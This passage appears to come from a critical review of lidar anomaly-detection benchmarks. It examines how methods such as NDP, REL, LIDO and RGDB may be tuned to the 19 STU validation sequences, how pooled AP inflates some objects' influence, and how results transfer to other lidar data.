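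The hidden set doesn't seem much harder in general, since the two old baselines find about the same share of objects in both sets. This assumes that their validation scores cover all 19 sequences, which is not quite certain. More likely, REL and NDP suit the validation set better. Both use DBSCAN to group flagged points into objects, which depends on a threshold. A threshold that works for 19 sequences may cut off too much or too little on 51 others.

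LIDO's AP almost halved on the hidden set, even though Mosco and colleagues trained it without any STU data. So part of the drop probably comes from the objects rather than from tuning.

Jiang and colleagues report RGDB's results only on the validation set, where they compare it with COVAL. RGDB's AP on the hidden set would be about 74 if it fell by the same proportion as NDP's, and about 49 if it fell by the same proportion as LIDO's. Both figures are far above the 2025 baselines, but the range is too wide to say how RGDB would compare with NDP on the hidden set.

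### Nineteen sequences from one car

Researchers have now used the same 19 sequences to develop many detectors. Even without training on them, a team can fit its method to them by trying several versions and keeping the best. In NDP, AP ranged from 68.00 to 74.24 depending on the softer target for unlabelled points, and from 70.14 to 74.24 depending on the size of the learned table. In both cases the published detector uses the value with the highest validation AP. Point Raise's pulling strength (AP 6.57 to 10.68) and ReinSeg's limit on the camera adjustment (AP 31.33 to 35.67) were also set to the values with the highest validation AP.

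The point at which training stops can matter even more. Jiang and colleagues found that SCAD, trained on its own, had an AP of 87.26 partway through and 63.89 at the end. With guidance from SRR, it went from 81.24 to 83.31 over the same period. The guidance made training more stable, but the unguided branch scored higher at its best. Stopping at that point would have given a very different result, but finding it requires the validation labels. The ReinSeg team avoided this problem by choosing its final model using only normal scans.

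RGDB's 1.03-point lead over COVAL is too small, compared with differences of this size, to show which is better. RGDB also uses up to five scans at a time, while COVAL uses one.

The set contains few distinct objects, and pooling all the points gives some objects great influence on the score. A cube half a metre wide returns about 530 points at 5 m with STU's lidar. If it stays near that distance for one second, it supplies about 5,300 points, or 6% of all the anomalous points in the set. ReinSeg's results show the effect of pooling, as the cameras and the extra layers raised the pooled AP by 5.65 points but the average AP per sequence by only 3.07.

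The normal training scans and all the test scans come from the same car with the same lidar. Detectors that learn what normal scans look like stand to benefit most from this. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that normal points unlike those in training may cause false alarms. A different lidar, or the same one on a taller vehicle, would probably produce many such points.

### Results on other lidar data

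Li and colleagues also tested REL and NDP on SemanticKITTI, with "other-object" and "other-structure" as the unknown classes. NDP had an AP of 70.12 and REL 67.32, against 53.86 for the simpler Max Logit. Max Logit is far closer to the new methods here than on STU, where its AP is about 2. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety in these classes. The classes are also among the unlabelled points that NDP uses in training, so NDP may have learned to recognise them directly, and the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect an object absent from training, such as a ladder.

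LIDO scores much lower on other data than on STU. Its AP was between 4 and 11 on real scans into which Mosco and colleagues inserted furniture, even though it had trained on scans from the same sensors. They suspect that LIDO mistakes ordinary objects with few points for anomalies, which would also be a problem for cars with a sparser lidar than STU's. They couldn't compare it with NDP, whose artificial bumps might help on these scans too.

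The highest AP in the first DriveOSS results was 12.6, but DriveOSS and STU define anomalies differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. RGDB was tested only on STU, so the evidence that a lidar detector can reach an AP of 90 comes from one car and 19 short recordings, about three and a quarter minutes of driving in total.
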